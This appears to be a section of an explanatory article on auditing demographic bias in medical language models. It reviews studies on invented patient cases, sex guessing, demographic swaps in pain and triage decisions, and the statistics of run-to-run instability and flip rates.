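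GPT-4 probably had not learned anything so extreme, because the prompts did not ask for a representative sample. *Coding Inequity*, an earlier version of the study by Zack, Lehman and colleagues, lists all ten prompts. One asks for a "typical patient", and the others ask for things like an example, a case report or a training case. Each request was also separate, so GPT-4 had no access to its earlier cases and could not vary the patients to balance them. If 61% of heart attack patients were men, a medical writer who knew this but always described the most common kind of patient would describe a man in all 1,000 cases. Docking and colleagues accept that their models may have been producing prototypes in the same way.

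This explanation fits heart attacks and rheumatoid arthritis, but not sarcoidosis. The most common sarcoidosis patient is White, but GPT-4 almost always wrote about the group with the highest risk. Textbook authors may do the same, because a raised risk is worth teaching. The sarcoidosis result is therefore compatible with correct knowledge of the rates, even though the cases misrepresent who has the disease. A better test would ask for 100 patients at once who reflect the US population, or ask directly for the rate in each group. Docking and colleagues similarly suggest showing the model its earlier cases or telling it to match the epidemiological data.

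### Guessing a patient's sex

A related test gives the model a case and asks it to guess the patient's sex. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, used 50 new cases written by clinicians across 44 specialties. The cases did not mention the patient's sex, and the clinicians designed them so that the first steps towards a diagnosis would be the same for men and women. Four models had to answer "male" or "female" ten times for each case.

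ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) answered "female" 70% of the time overall, DeepSeek 61%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%. The cases were identical, so the models can't all have been applying the correct rates. All four models answered "female" every time for psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology, and "male" every time for cardiology and urology.

Real disease rates are very unlikely to account for this. Depression and generalised anxiety disorder are 1.5 to 2 times as common in women as in men, so women make up 60–67% of patients. A model that reproduced this proportion would answer "female" about six or seven times out of ten. Even at 67%, the chance of ten "female" answers in a row is under 2%, and the chance that four models would all do this is about one in 11 million.

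Part of the uniformity comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. These results are for a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds between two possible answers. Odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1, so a 67% probability of "female" becomes 80%. Even at 80%, the chance of forty "female" answers in a row is only about one in 7,500.

Tsintsiper and colleagues conclude that the models were completing stereotypes rather than reproducing disease rates. They are right that a ratio of 2 to 1 can't justify treating the patient's sex as certain. But when a model has to pick one sex, a modest difference in rates can lead to the same answer every time. If two thirds of patients are women, always guessing "female" is right 67% of the time, while guessing "female" for a random two thirds of patients and "male" for the rest is right only 56% of the time. A model that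 had learned the correct ratio and maximized its accuracy would therefore always answer "female".

The team's second experiment suggests that forcing the models to choose a sex did affect the results. When the models could decline to answer, ChatGPT always declined, Claude declined 84% of the time and Gemini 80%. DeepSeek declined 58% of the time and named a sex in the rest of its answers, although the cases gave no good basis for one. The specialty results are also hard to interpret, because 50 cases spread over 44 specialties leave most specialties with a single case. "100% of psychiatry" may therefore mean one patient, whose story perhaps contained some detail that the models associated with women.

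### Where the associations come from

The *Cross-Care* study compared models' associations with both real disease rates and the models' training text. Chen and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [Demographic Group] in America". They filled in each group and ranked the groups by the score the model gave the sentence. They made a second ranking by counting how often words for each group appeared near the disease in the Pile, the text collection used to train some of the models. For the 15 diseases with good enough national survey data, they made a third ranking from real prevalence.

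Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. For the models trained only on the Pile, tau between the models' rankings and real prevalence was near zero at every model size. Tau was usually higher when their rankings were compared with the word counts, especially for gender. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, which were trained on other text, matched real prevalence no better, with values from −0.73 to 0.33 and a median of −0.05. Neither refinement using human feedback nor further training on medical text brought the rankings closer to real prevalence.

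The Qwen models' links also varied with the language of the prompt, although disease rates in America don't. The models tended to link diseases to Asian people when the prompt was in English or Chinese, and to Black people when it was in Spanish or French. Chen and colleagues have no good explanation, but suspect that the mix of training text matters more than later refinement.

The associations therefore seem to come partly from the text and hardly at all from real disease rates. As in Soetan's audit, simple word counts explain only some of the text's influence.

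The near-zero match with real prevalence is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because *Cross-Care* partly confuses the rate of a disease within a group with that group's share of patients. The survey data give the rate within each group, which is often highest for Indigenous Americans. But the example template is about which group most patients belong to, and Indigenous Americans are too small a group to be the majority of patients with any common disease. A model that judged this sentence correctly would usually favour "White" and score badly. White was also the group mentioned most often for 87 of the 89 diseases in the Pile, although those counts include phrases like "white blood cells".

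In English, the Llama 2 and Mistral models tended to favour "Black", even though most patients are not Black. But the study can't show how far the models' estimates of risk were from the truth.

### What generated patients reveal about diagnosis

Skewed counts do direct harm when the invented patients are used for teaching or training. Medical students who learn from GPT-4's cases would rarely see a White man with sarcoidosis, and developers might train other models on the same cases. For diagnosis, the counts show only that a model links a group to a disease when it has no other information about the patient, not how it uses a real patient's symptoms and test results.

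Researchers can also reverse the test by giving the model the group and asking about the illness. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four models fill in a depression questionnaire for people described by race, gender identity, income and relationship status. Keough told the models to base their answers on how likely each symptom was for such a person, and named two federal data sources. Scores run from 0 to 24. In a US health survey, the average is 3.24 for Black adults and 2.91 for White adults. Across 28,800 responses, and leaving out the transgender people described, the models' averages were about 7.0 and 7.2 respectively, so the small real gap disappeared or slightly reversed.

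The income gap grew instead, from about 2.0 points among real adults to about 4.8 in the models' answers, with low-income people scoring higher in both. The low-income descriptions also mentioned Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and its members have more symptoms. Allowing for this raises the real gap to about 3.3, still well short of 4.8. The high scores overall may partly reflect the fact that people who fill in psychiatric questionnaires are more likely than others to be unwell, but this does not easily explain why one gap vanished while another widened. Keough also found that 97.3% of the cases with high scores satisfied a formal rule for diagnosing depression, so a doctor who checked them one at a time would have noticed little wrong.

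Keough's models therefore had distorted starting estimates for groups, in the direction that matters for diagnosis. But the descriptions contained no symptoms, and a distorted starting estimate has little effect once the medical evidence is strong.

Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, tested how GPT-4o invents patients and how it diagnoses them. When GPT-4o wrote 1,000 heart attack cases, 927 of the patients (92.7%) were men, compared with about 61% in reality. Read as disease rates, these proportions would exaggerate men's risk relative to women's about eightfold. The team then took 50 real hospital notes on patients with cardiovascular disease, made a male and a female version of each, and had GPT-4o list the ten most likely diagnoses 100 times per version.

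The position of the correct diagnosis differed significantly between the male and female versions for 11 of the 50 notes. It was lower on the list for women in eight and for men in three. The largest difference was for a bulge in the main artery of the abdomen, which had an average position of 6.2 for men and 9.1 for women. The smallest difference was 0.04 places, far too little to matter. Two of the 11 notes were about heart attacks, and the correct diagnosis ranked lower for women in both, by 0.7 places in one and 0.4 in the other. In the second, GPT-4o nearly always left the correct diagnosis off the list for both sexes.

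Although the exaggeration in the invented patients was eightfold, the diagnoses thus shifted by less than one place in the ranking. GPT-4o's estimates of risk may have been less distorted than the patients it invented, or the details in the notes may have outweighed those estimates. Krieger and colleagues' results can't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that the demographics of invented patients don't reliably predict the size of a diagnostic error.

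A small average effect across many diseases can conceal large effects in particular cases, because a stereotype that misleads the model in one case may be irrelevant in the next. Zack and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 19 teaching cases, chosen because the list of likely diagnoses should be the same for every group. Changing the patient's race or gender significantly affected the ranking of the correct diagnosis in seven of them. In one, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by glandular fever. GPT-4 put glandular fever first for every White patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men, for whom it sometimes put gonorrhoea first. It did not do consistently worse for any group across the 19 cases, and *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, cites another study that found no significant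 racial difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy.

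## What does changing only the patient's demographics show?

A demographic swap compares a model's answers to versions of a case that differ only in the patient's demographics. Zack and colleagues ran one when they changed only the race or gender in their teaching cases and compared GPT-4's lists of diagnoses. Because researchers control every word of the case, they can attribute a consistent difference between the answers to the words they changed. It is harder to tell whether the difference is a mistake, and swap studies have produced conflicting results.

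### How a swap works

Researchers start with real records or vignettes written for the test, then remove cases in which the attribute being changed is medically relevant. For example, *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* used 19 teaching cases about complaints such as chest pain, headache and cough, which had little or no link to the patient's demographics. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) applied the swap to triage, the quick assessment in an emergency department that determines how soon each patient gets care. They left out pregnancy-related visits and made no swapped version of 22 other cases tied to one sex, such as those involving the prostate or ovaries.

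This step removes only the clearest cases. Both studies kept chest pain, for example, even though heart attacks are more common in men, which could justify slightly different answers for a man and a woman.

Young and Matthews changed the patient's gender and first name but kept the age, complaint, vital signs, history and medications. Keeping the rest of the text unchanged can create unlikely patients. If the medication list includes a contraceptive pill, the male version describes a man who takes it, and the model may respond to that unlikely combination rather than to his sex.

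The researchers then write one version of the case for each label, ideally with an unlabelled version too. Suppose a model recommends a scan for 60% of patients labelled rich and 40% of those labelled poor. A rate of 40% for unlabelled patients would show that the "rich" label raises the rate, while a rate of 60% would show that the "poor" label lowers it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), a test of OpenAI's health tool for consumers, stated the race of Black patients but not of White patients, so it compared Black patients with patients of unstated race, whom the model may or may not have taken to be White. Because a model may assume details that a case leaves out, an unlabelled patient isn't a perfectly neutral standard.

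Finally, the researchers compare the answers. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer changes after the swap. It includes changes in both directions, so a study also needs to count how often each group does worse. The study should also compare the flip rate with the instability floor, which is how often the answer changes when researchers run the identical prompt again.

### The effect that a swap isolates

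A patient's group can influence a model's answer along several paths:

- group → biology, exposures and past care → symptoms and test results → answer
- group → how the doctor sees the patient → wording of the note → answer
- group → stated label → answer

A *path-specific effect* is the part of the group's influence that travels along one of these paths. A swap sets the label by hand and holds the findings and the wording fixed, so it measures only the path through the label. This is the *direct effect* of the label:

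direct effect = answer(same findings, label A) − answer(same findings, label B)

A swap will miss the other paths, which can matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that words casting doubt on the patient, like those that Beach and colleagues counted, appear in 30% of one group's notes and 10% of the other's. A model recommends strong pain relief for 80% of patients when the words are absent and 60% when they are present, and the demographic label has no effect on its output. A swap would find no difference, but the model would recommend strong pain relief for 74% of the first group and 78% of the second, because doctors used the doubting words more often in the first group's notes. To find this effect, researchers would have to edit those words.

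Young and Matthews base their design on counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. By this definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to another group. Changing only the patient's demographics can't fully test the definition taken literally, because a patient from another group might also have had a different job, neighbourhood or test results.

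A swap also can't show whether the model responded to the label by using a sound base rate or by repeating a stereotype. Even the 17-point gap that Bayes' rule justified in the earlier example would count as a large demographic effect in a swap. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers chose their cases.

### The largest swap study

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published the largest study of this kind in Nature Medicine in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, repeating each case with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Young and Matthews add that half of the cases were real and half synthetic.

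For each patient, the models had to decide whether the case was urgent, how much testing to do (from none to advanced imaging such as CT or MRI), where to treat the patient (from outpatient care to intensive care), and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller version of the study, lists these options.

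The Nature Medicine study compared the models' answers with doctors' judgements and with each model's own answer to the case without a demographic label. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports from the abstract that the models more often directed patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive interventions or mental health assessments. For some LGBTQIA+ labels, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. They recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for patients labelled as high-income, while patients with low- or middle-income labels often got basic tests or none. These differences persisted after correction for the number of comparisons.

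The six-to-sevenfold figure combines the effect of the label with the model's general tendency to refer too many people. For example, doctors might refer 10% of the patients, while a model refers 30% of them without a label and 65% with one. The model then refers labelled patients 6.5 times as often as doctors would, but the label only about doubles the model's referral rate. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* repeats the figure as a comparison with other groups of patients, which would be a much stronger finding than the one in the abstract.

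Most of these differences have no obvious medical reason. Being gay does not make a mental health assessment necessary for someone with a broken wrist, and a high income is not a reason for a CT scan. The unhoused label is different because some of the questions depend on where the patient lives. A doctor who sends a patient home to rest and keep a wound clean assumes the patient has a home. Admitting an unhoused patient with the same wound may be good care, so it is weaker evidence of a shortcut if this label changes the choice of treatment.

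The direction of the results is also unusual. The models often recommended more care for marginalised patients, except for imaging in poorer patients. If they had simply copied the neglect of marginalised patients, they would have recommended less. More care is not always better, because an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks and an unwarranted psychiatric referral can make later doctors take physical symptoms less seriously.

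### A pain audit that found almost nothing

In November 2026, Young and Matthews published *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, which studied demographic swaps in an area where human bias is well documented. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each pairing a model with a particular reasoning setting. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models of many sizes. Each patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, and the researchers compared each of the other seven identities with the White man. They stated the patient's identity with a label in half of the comparisons and signalled it with a name in the other half.

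The researchers tested all 24 configurations on six cases of acute pain that they had written with the help of a language model. They also tested 17 of the configurations on 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinician. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a treatment. In the Q-Pain cases, the options were no opioid, a low dose or a high dose.

None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests, but 672 of them (24 configurations × 2 kinds of signal × 2 outcomes × 7 identities) had practically no chance of doing so. Those 672 used only six cases, so the differences between two patients can have only 64 patterns of plus and minus signs, and the smallest possible p-value is 2 ÷ 64, or about 0.03. This is far too large to survive a correction for 1,386 tests. The evidence therefore comes almost entirely from the 714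 comparisons that used the Q-Pain cases, none of which would have remained significant even after a correction for those 714 alone.

A study may fail to find a difference only because it was too small. Young and Matthews therefore also tested for equivalence, by checking whether the whole range of plausible values for a difference lay within a chosen limit. All the differences in pain ratings were within one point, and 237 of the 238 from the Q-Pain cases were within a quarter of a point. A change of about two points matters to patients with chronic pain, so this is strong evidence that these models rated pain almost identically for all eight identities in these cases.

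The evidence on opioids is weaker. In 229 of the 238 Q-Pain comparisons, the data could rule out a difference of more than 10 percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid, but in only 170 could they rule out a difference of more than 5 points. For high doses, the corresponding numbers were 222 and 118. The six other cases were too few to rule out differences of about 20 points. A 5-point gap would matter in a hospital that treats thousands of patients in pain, and much of the data is compatible with one.

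Six differences did remain significant after a milder correction applied within each configuration, and all of them favoured Black patients over the White man. The largest difference in treatment was for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on, which offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to the White man. Young and Matthews suggest, but did not test, that developers' later training may teach models to be careful when a prompt states the patient's race.

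A demographic swap can easily miss a bias, as the researchers' pilot shows. The pilot cases included the patient's own pain rating, such as "9/10". Two of the four models repeated the patient's number every time, and the other two did so in 83.3% and 60.8% of their answers. Because the models were copying a number, the patient's identity could hardly affect the answer. The researchers removed the ratings and described the patients' behaviour instead.

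The final cases may have some of the same problem. In each of the six cases, Llama 3.2 3B gave every patient the same pain rating. In the Q-Pain cases, nine of the 17 configurations offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time. They could still have offered opioids less often to other patients, but a model that nearly always offers one is unlikely to reveal a slight bias. The clinician's reference answer in all 50 cases was to offer a low dose, so the audit couldn't show whether models treat patients differently when the right decision is to withhold an opioid.

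The answers differed much more between models than between patients. For the White man, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose in 6% of its answers and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%.

### Swaps in emergency triage

Triage studies have found larger demographic effects, though not always against the groups that fare worse in real hospitals. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, used public records of real emergency patients from a Boston hospital. They wrote 12 versions of each record, combining two sexes with six racial groups. After they removed patients with too much missing data, 190 patients remained, giving 2,280 versions. Seven models assigned each version a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

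Five of the seven models showed a statistically significant effect of race, sex or their combination. The other two, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the reasoning model o3-mini, did not. For identical medical information, GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and White men 3.05. Lee and colleagues' results show White men as the lowest priority in only three of the seven models, including one tie, although they write that this was true of all the models.

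Analyzing race and sex together revealed differences that separate averages would have hidden. Claude 3 Sonnet rated women about 0.27 of a level more urgent than men overall, but the gap was about 0.10 among White patients and 0.45 among Asian patients.

Young and Matthews' *EQUITRIAGE* also drew on Boston emergency records but on a much larger scale, with 9,346 pairs of cases. The two cases in a pair differed in the patient's gender and first name. The study reports each model's flip rate and the ratio of flips that made the woman less urgent to flips that made the man less urgent. Together, these figures give the share of pairs in each direction:

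| Model | Flip rate | Woman less urgent | Man less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% |

Nemotron had the highest flip rate, but its flips disadvantaged women and men almost equally. DeepSeek's flip rate was less than a third of Nemotron's, but its flips were the most skewed against women. Ranking the models by flip rate alone would therefore miss that DeepSeek consistently disadvantaged women. Nemotron's flips still matter, because the urgency assigned to a patient shouldn't depend on an irrelevant change to the text. But they may show that the model is erratic rather than that it favours one sex.

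*EQUITRIAGE* also cites a study by Guerra-Adames and colleagues of more than 150,000 admissions at a Bordeaux hospital. Their model gave the less urgent score to the female version of a case about 2.1% more often than to the male version. This is close to the net figure of about 1.7 percentage points for Gemini-3-Flash and below the 4.4 points for DeepSeek.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found no significant effect of race or gender, but it could have missed a large one. The study used 60 cases in 16 versions each. Among the urgent cases with one clearly correct answer, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency for 19 of 112 Black patients and 16 of 112 patients of unstated race. The estimated odds ratio was 1.96, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 7.53, so the data are compatible with Black patients having anywhere from about half to more than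 seven times the odds of this error. The paper's abstract says that the intervals did not exclude clinically meaningful differences.

The same test did detect an effect when the text said that family or friends had played down the patient's symptoms. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted for 13.3% of these patients, compared with 3.3% of the others. The tool was thus sensitive to some medically doubtful information, and the test was large enough to detect an effect of that size.

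### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in many ways, so it is difficult to say which difference explains the conflict. The kind of decision is a good candidate. The Nature Medicine study's most striking result concerned mental health referrals, while the pain audit covered pain ratings and opioids. In the 2024 version of the Nature Medicine study, Omar and colleagues found the largest and most frequent differences between demographic groups in mental health assessment, followed by treatment, testing and triage. The models, cases and labels were the same for all four questions, so the kind of decision evidently affects how much the answers vary with demographics.

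It also makes sense that mental health would stand out, because medical writing often links being gay, transgender or homeless to depression and suicide. That link can affect a yes/no answer about a mental health assessment much more directly than it can affect a pain rating for a kidney stone.

The studies also tested different labels. The pain audit varied only race and sex, while the Nature Medicine study also varied housing, income, gender identity and sexual orientation. Young and Matthews cite a 2026 triage study by Philip Jarrett and colleagues that compared several labels and judged the models' decisions against what later happened to the patients. Labels for homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but those for race, language and insurance did not. This is consistent with the pain audit, which found no racial differences. But the Nature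 Medicine study and Lee and colleagues did find effects of race, so the choice of labels can explain only part of the disagreement between studies.

Another possibility is that newer models are less biased. Results on the Q-Pain cases offer some support for this, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed significant differences between groups in 2021 and the 2026 models showed almost none. But the two studies used different prompts and methods, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone.

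For mental health referrals, a direct test found no improvement. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, tested GPT-5 on 500 of their emergency cases, with the same four questions, 32 labels and an unlabelled version. GPT-5's answers varied with the label as much as GPT-4o's had, and seemed to vary more on several measures. It recommended mental health screening for 100% of patients with several of the LGBTQIA+ labels, while GPT-4o had recommended it for 41–73% of patients in comparable groups. Later training may have removed the notorious bias about pain but left the one about mental health, which can look like concern for the patient. Omiye and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for racial falsehoods, but nobody has tested it for these biases.

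The answer format can also change the apparent size of an effect. Suppose a label raises the probability that a model will answer "yes" from 45% to 55%. If the model always gives its more probable answer, its response to a yes/no question will change from "no" to "yes", while its rating on a scale from 0 to 10 might change slightly or not at all. Young and Matthews' pain audit required short answers in a fixed format, and they accept that this may have suppressed biases that free text would reveal, though they did not test it. They cite an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, where switching from rating candidates to ranking them had effects as large as the demographic ones.

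Having the model reason step by step before it answers has produced mixed results. In Lee and colleagues' study, it reduced GPT-4o mini's gap between Native Hawaiian women and White men from 0.66 to 0.23 of a level. In *EQUITRIAGE*, it raised the flip rate in four of five models. For DeepSeek, the rate rose from 12.0% to 57.5%. The ratio of DeepSeek's flips against women to flips against men fell from 2.15 to 1.35, but the net disadvantage for women roughly doubled, from 4.4% to 8.6% of pairs, because there were so many more flips. In the pain audit, switching reasoning on changed the models' general level of treatment much more than it changed the differences between patients.

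Finally, the studies differ in what they treat as an independent observation. If a model answers each of six cases five times for each of two patients, a researcher can compare 30 pairs of answers, but from only six cases. Treating the pairs as independent can make a quirk of one case look like a general pattern. Young and Matthews analysed some of their results both ways. When they counted pairs, Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of Hispanic women 0.12 points higher than that of White men, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.015. When they counted cases, the interval for this difference ran from 0.00 to 0.28, so the difference was no longer clearly above zero. The choice between pairs and cases can decide whether a tiny difference counts as a finding, but it can't explain why a model refers every patient with a certain label for mental health screening.

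The evidence therefore best supports the kind of decision as the explanation, with some support for the labels. The obvious next experiment would ask the same models both the mental health question and the pain questions, using the same cases and labels.

### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist at Yale, raised a more basic objection to this way of thinking in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). Many studies of discrimination treat race as a property that could in principle change while everything else about a person stayed the same. Kohler-Hausmann argues that race can't be separated in this way because it is a social category, consisting partly of the treatment, places and opportunities that come with membership. Removing all of these to isolate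 "race itself" leaves little more than skin colour, which isn't what people mean by race when they ask whether a hospital discriminates.

The objection is a serious one in medicine. A researcher might imagine a Black patient with the same income, neighbourhood, exposure to polluted air and past treatment by doctors as a given White patient. Such a patient may exist, but is hardly typical of Black Americans. The researcher also has to decide which of these facts to hold fixed. In Kohler-Hausmann's view, that decision depends on a theory of what race is and which kinds of treatment are unfair, so the researcher can't get the theory from the experiment.

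A demographic swap on a language model can avoid the metaphysical part of this objection, because the researcher changes a text rather than a person. Replacing "White" with "Black" in a sentence is a well-defined operation. The two versions are otherwise identical, and the model has no information about the patient beyond the text. The result shows how sensitive the model is to a word, without requiring any claim about what the patient would have been like as a member of another race.

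The objection applies again when researchers draw conclusions about patients. Changing the label can change what the rest of the text means, as it does when an unhoused patient is told to rest at home. Young and Matthews also point out that real notes, unlike their own pain cases, seldom introduce someone as "a 38-year-old Black woman". A model may therefore respond differently to the demographic signals found in a hospital.

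Changing the demographics also can't show whether the two answers should be the same. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that triage should not depend on sex or race, because the current guidelines for the American triage scale contain no rules based on demographics, but they accept that sex, in particular, may sometimes justify a different decision.

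## When is a changed answer more than random variation?

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If its answer changes in 10% of cases when researchers rerun the prompt, a flip rate of 10% after a demographic swap may have nothing to do with the patient's group. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the instability floor, the share of answers that change between identical runs.

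### Why identical prompts can get different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate, because the software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A different token early in an answer can change the rest of it. Answers still vary at a temperature of 0, even though the software then always picks the most probable token. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at this setting GPT-4o mini produced different outputs about a quarter of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth of the time.

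*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains how rounding and server load can change a model's answer. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the answer about one patient can depend on how many other people are using the system.

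The rounding differences are tiny, and they matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model through 32,640 prediction steps, first one text at a time and then in batches of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 steps (0.19%), all of them among the 4.3% of steps where the top two tokens were closest. When they repeated the one-at-a-time run, nothing changed. But a written answer takes many steps, so a small chance of a change at each step makes a change somewhere in the answer much more likely. Without the fix that the researchers were testing, 53.8% of the solutions to school maths problems differed in at least one place when the model was run the two ways.

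A difference in wording may leave the medical decision unchanged, so these figures do not show how often diagnoses or treatment recommendations change at random. Researchers have to measure that separately.

### How often medical decisions change by themselves

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured random variation with FairMedAgent, their software for testing medical agents (systems in which a model works through a task in several steps). In each of 16 invented cases, the model judged the case's urgency, ordered tests, received fixed results, decided on admission and intensive care, prescribed treatment and wrote up the visit. The team ran every case ten times with the same text and patient description, and recorded six yes/no decisions.

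Ten runs of each case make 45 pairs, so six decisions in 16 cases gave 4,320 pairs. The decision differed in 374 of them, or 8.7%. The rate was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for that last decision, so part of its high rate may come from a vague question. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision.

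That result was for one model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5. Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% for Qwen3 4B to 23.7% for Phi-3 Mini. These were the two smallest models of known size, so size did not predict the floor. The models ran at different default settings, which may explain some of the spread.

Running a model several times and taking the majority answer makes the answer more stable. With five runs per answer, the main model's floor fell from 8.7% to 5.3%, a reduction of 39% (95% interval 18% to 64%). Voting works best when a model gives the same answer in most runs. If it recommends admitting a patient in 90% of runs, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, but two five-run majorities disagree less than 2% of the time. If it recommends admission in 50% of runs, voting doesn't help.

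Setting the temperature to 0 removed the floor for three of the four models the team ran on its own computer and reduced it to 2.7% for the fourth. A model on an outside company's servers still had a floor of 2.3%. Either method is a fair test only if the hospital's system also uses it. A hospital that runs a model once at its default setting needs the floor for that setting.

Few audits report how often a model's answers change when the same prompt is rerun. Bellibatlu and colleagues list *EQUITRIAGE* among those that don't, so it is unclear how much of Nemotron's 43.8% flip rate was due to gender. They also point out that when Omar and colleagues reran 100 of their Nature Medicine cases five times, the overall distribution of answers was stable, but many individual answers could still have changed. For example, a model could admit 30 of 100 patients in every run but choose a different 30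 each time.

In the team's pilot, 6 of 24 decisions changed when they changed the patient from a privately insured White man to a Black woman on Medicaid. On its own, that result would have looked like evidence of bias, but 5 of 24 decisions also changed when they ran the White man again with an identical description. An accidental rewording of one prompt affected both counts, so neither is a clean measurement.

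### What a real effect adds to the flip rate

The relationship between the floor and the flip rate is exact for a yes/no decision. Suppose a model recommends a treatment with probability p when the patient has label A, and with probability q when the same patient has label B. Two runs with label A disagree if the first is a yes and the second a no, or the reverse:

floor for A = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

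In the same way, the floor for B is 2q(1 − q). A run with label A and a run with label B disagree with this probability:

expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

The average of the two floors is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting it from the flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², which is (p − q)². Therefore:

expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (p − q)²

If the label makes no difference, p equals q and the expected flip rate equals the floor. Otherwise, the expected flip rate exceeds the average of the two floors by the square of the difference between p and q. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the floors are 0.50 and 0.48, which average 0.49, and the expected flip rate is 0.50. One group gets the treatment 10 percentage points more often than the other, but this adds only one changed answer per 100 cases.

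| Probability for A | Probability for B | Floor for A | Average of both floors | Expected flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the model treats every patient in group B and only half of those in group A, yet the flip rate is still 0.50, the same as researchers would get by running group A twice. In the third row, the flip rate is lower than the floor for A, even though the label changes the probability by 10 points. A flip rate at or below the floor is therefore no evidence of fairness, particularly if researchers measured the floor for only one group. The right comparison is the average of both floors, but even then a moderate effect is barely detectable.

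### Counting which way the answers change

The direction of the changes is much more informative than their number. Suppose researchers run 100 cases once with each label, and the answer changes in 20. A 10–10 split between the groups is no sign of overall bias, but a 15–5 split may be.

McNemar's test calculates how often chance alone would produce changes at least as lopsided as those observed. It uses only the cases in which the two versions got different answers. If the label has no effect, a changed answer is equally likely to go either way, so 20 changed answers would split 15 to 5 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 4% of the time. This percentage is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 5%. The test needs only one run per label and no estimate of the floor.

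Based on the percentages in *EQUITRIAGE*, DeepSeek's answers changed against women in roughly 770 pairs and against men in roughly 350, a split far too uneven to be explained by chance. For GPT-4.1-Nano, the split was around 490 to 440, which chance could easily produce.

McNemar's test needs many cases to detect an effect reliably. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated studies in which a label raised the probability of an action by 10 percentage points, or by less where the probability was already near 100%. The test detected the effect in 0.4% of studies with 16 cases, 44% of those with 100 and 94% of those with 300.

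The test can also miss a label's effects when they go in opposite directions and cancel out. When the simulated label raised the probability in half of the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test detected an effect in only 5.2% of studies with 300 cases, little more than the 2.9% for a label with no effect.

To find such effects, researchers have to run each version of a case many times and compare the answers case by case. Krieger and colleagues found effects in both directions by doing this with their hospital notes.

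### How many cases, and how many comparisons?

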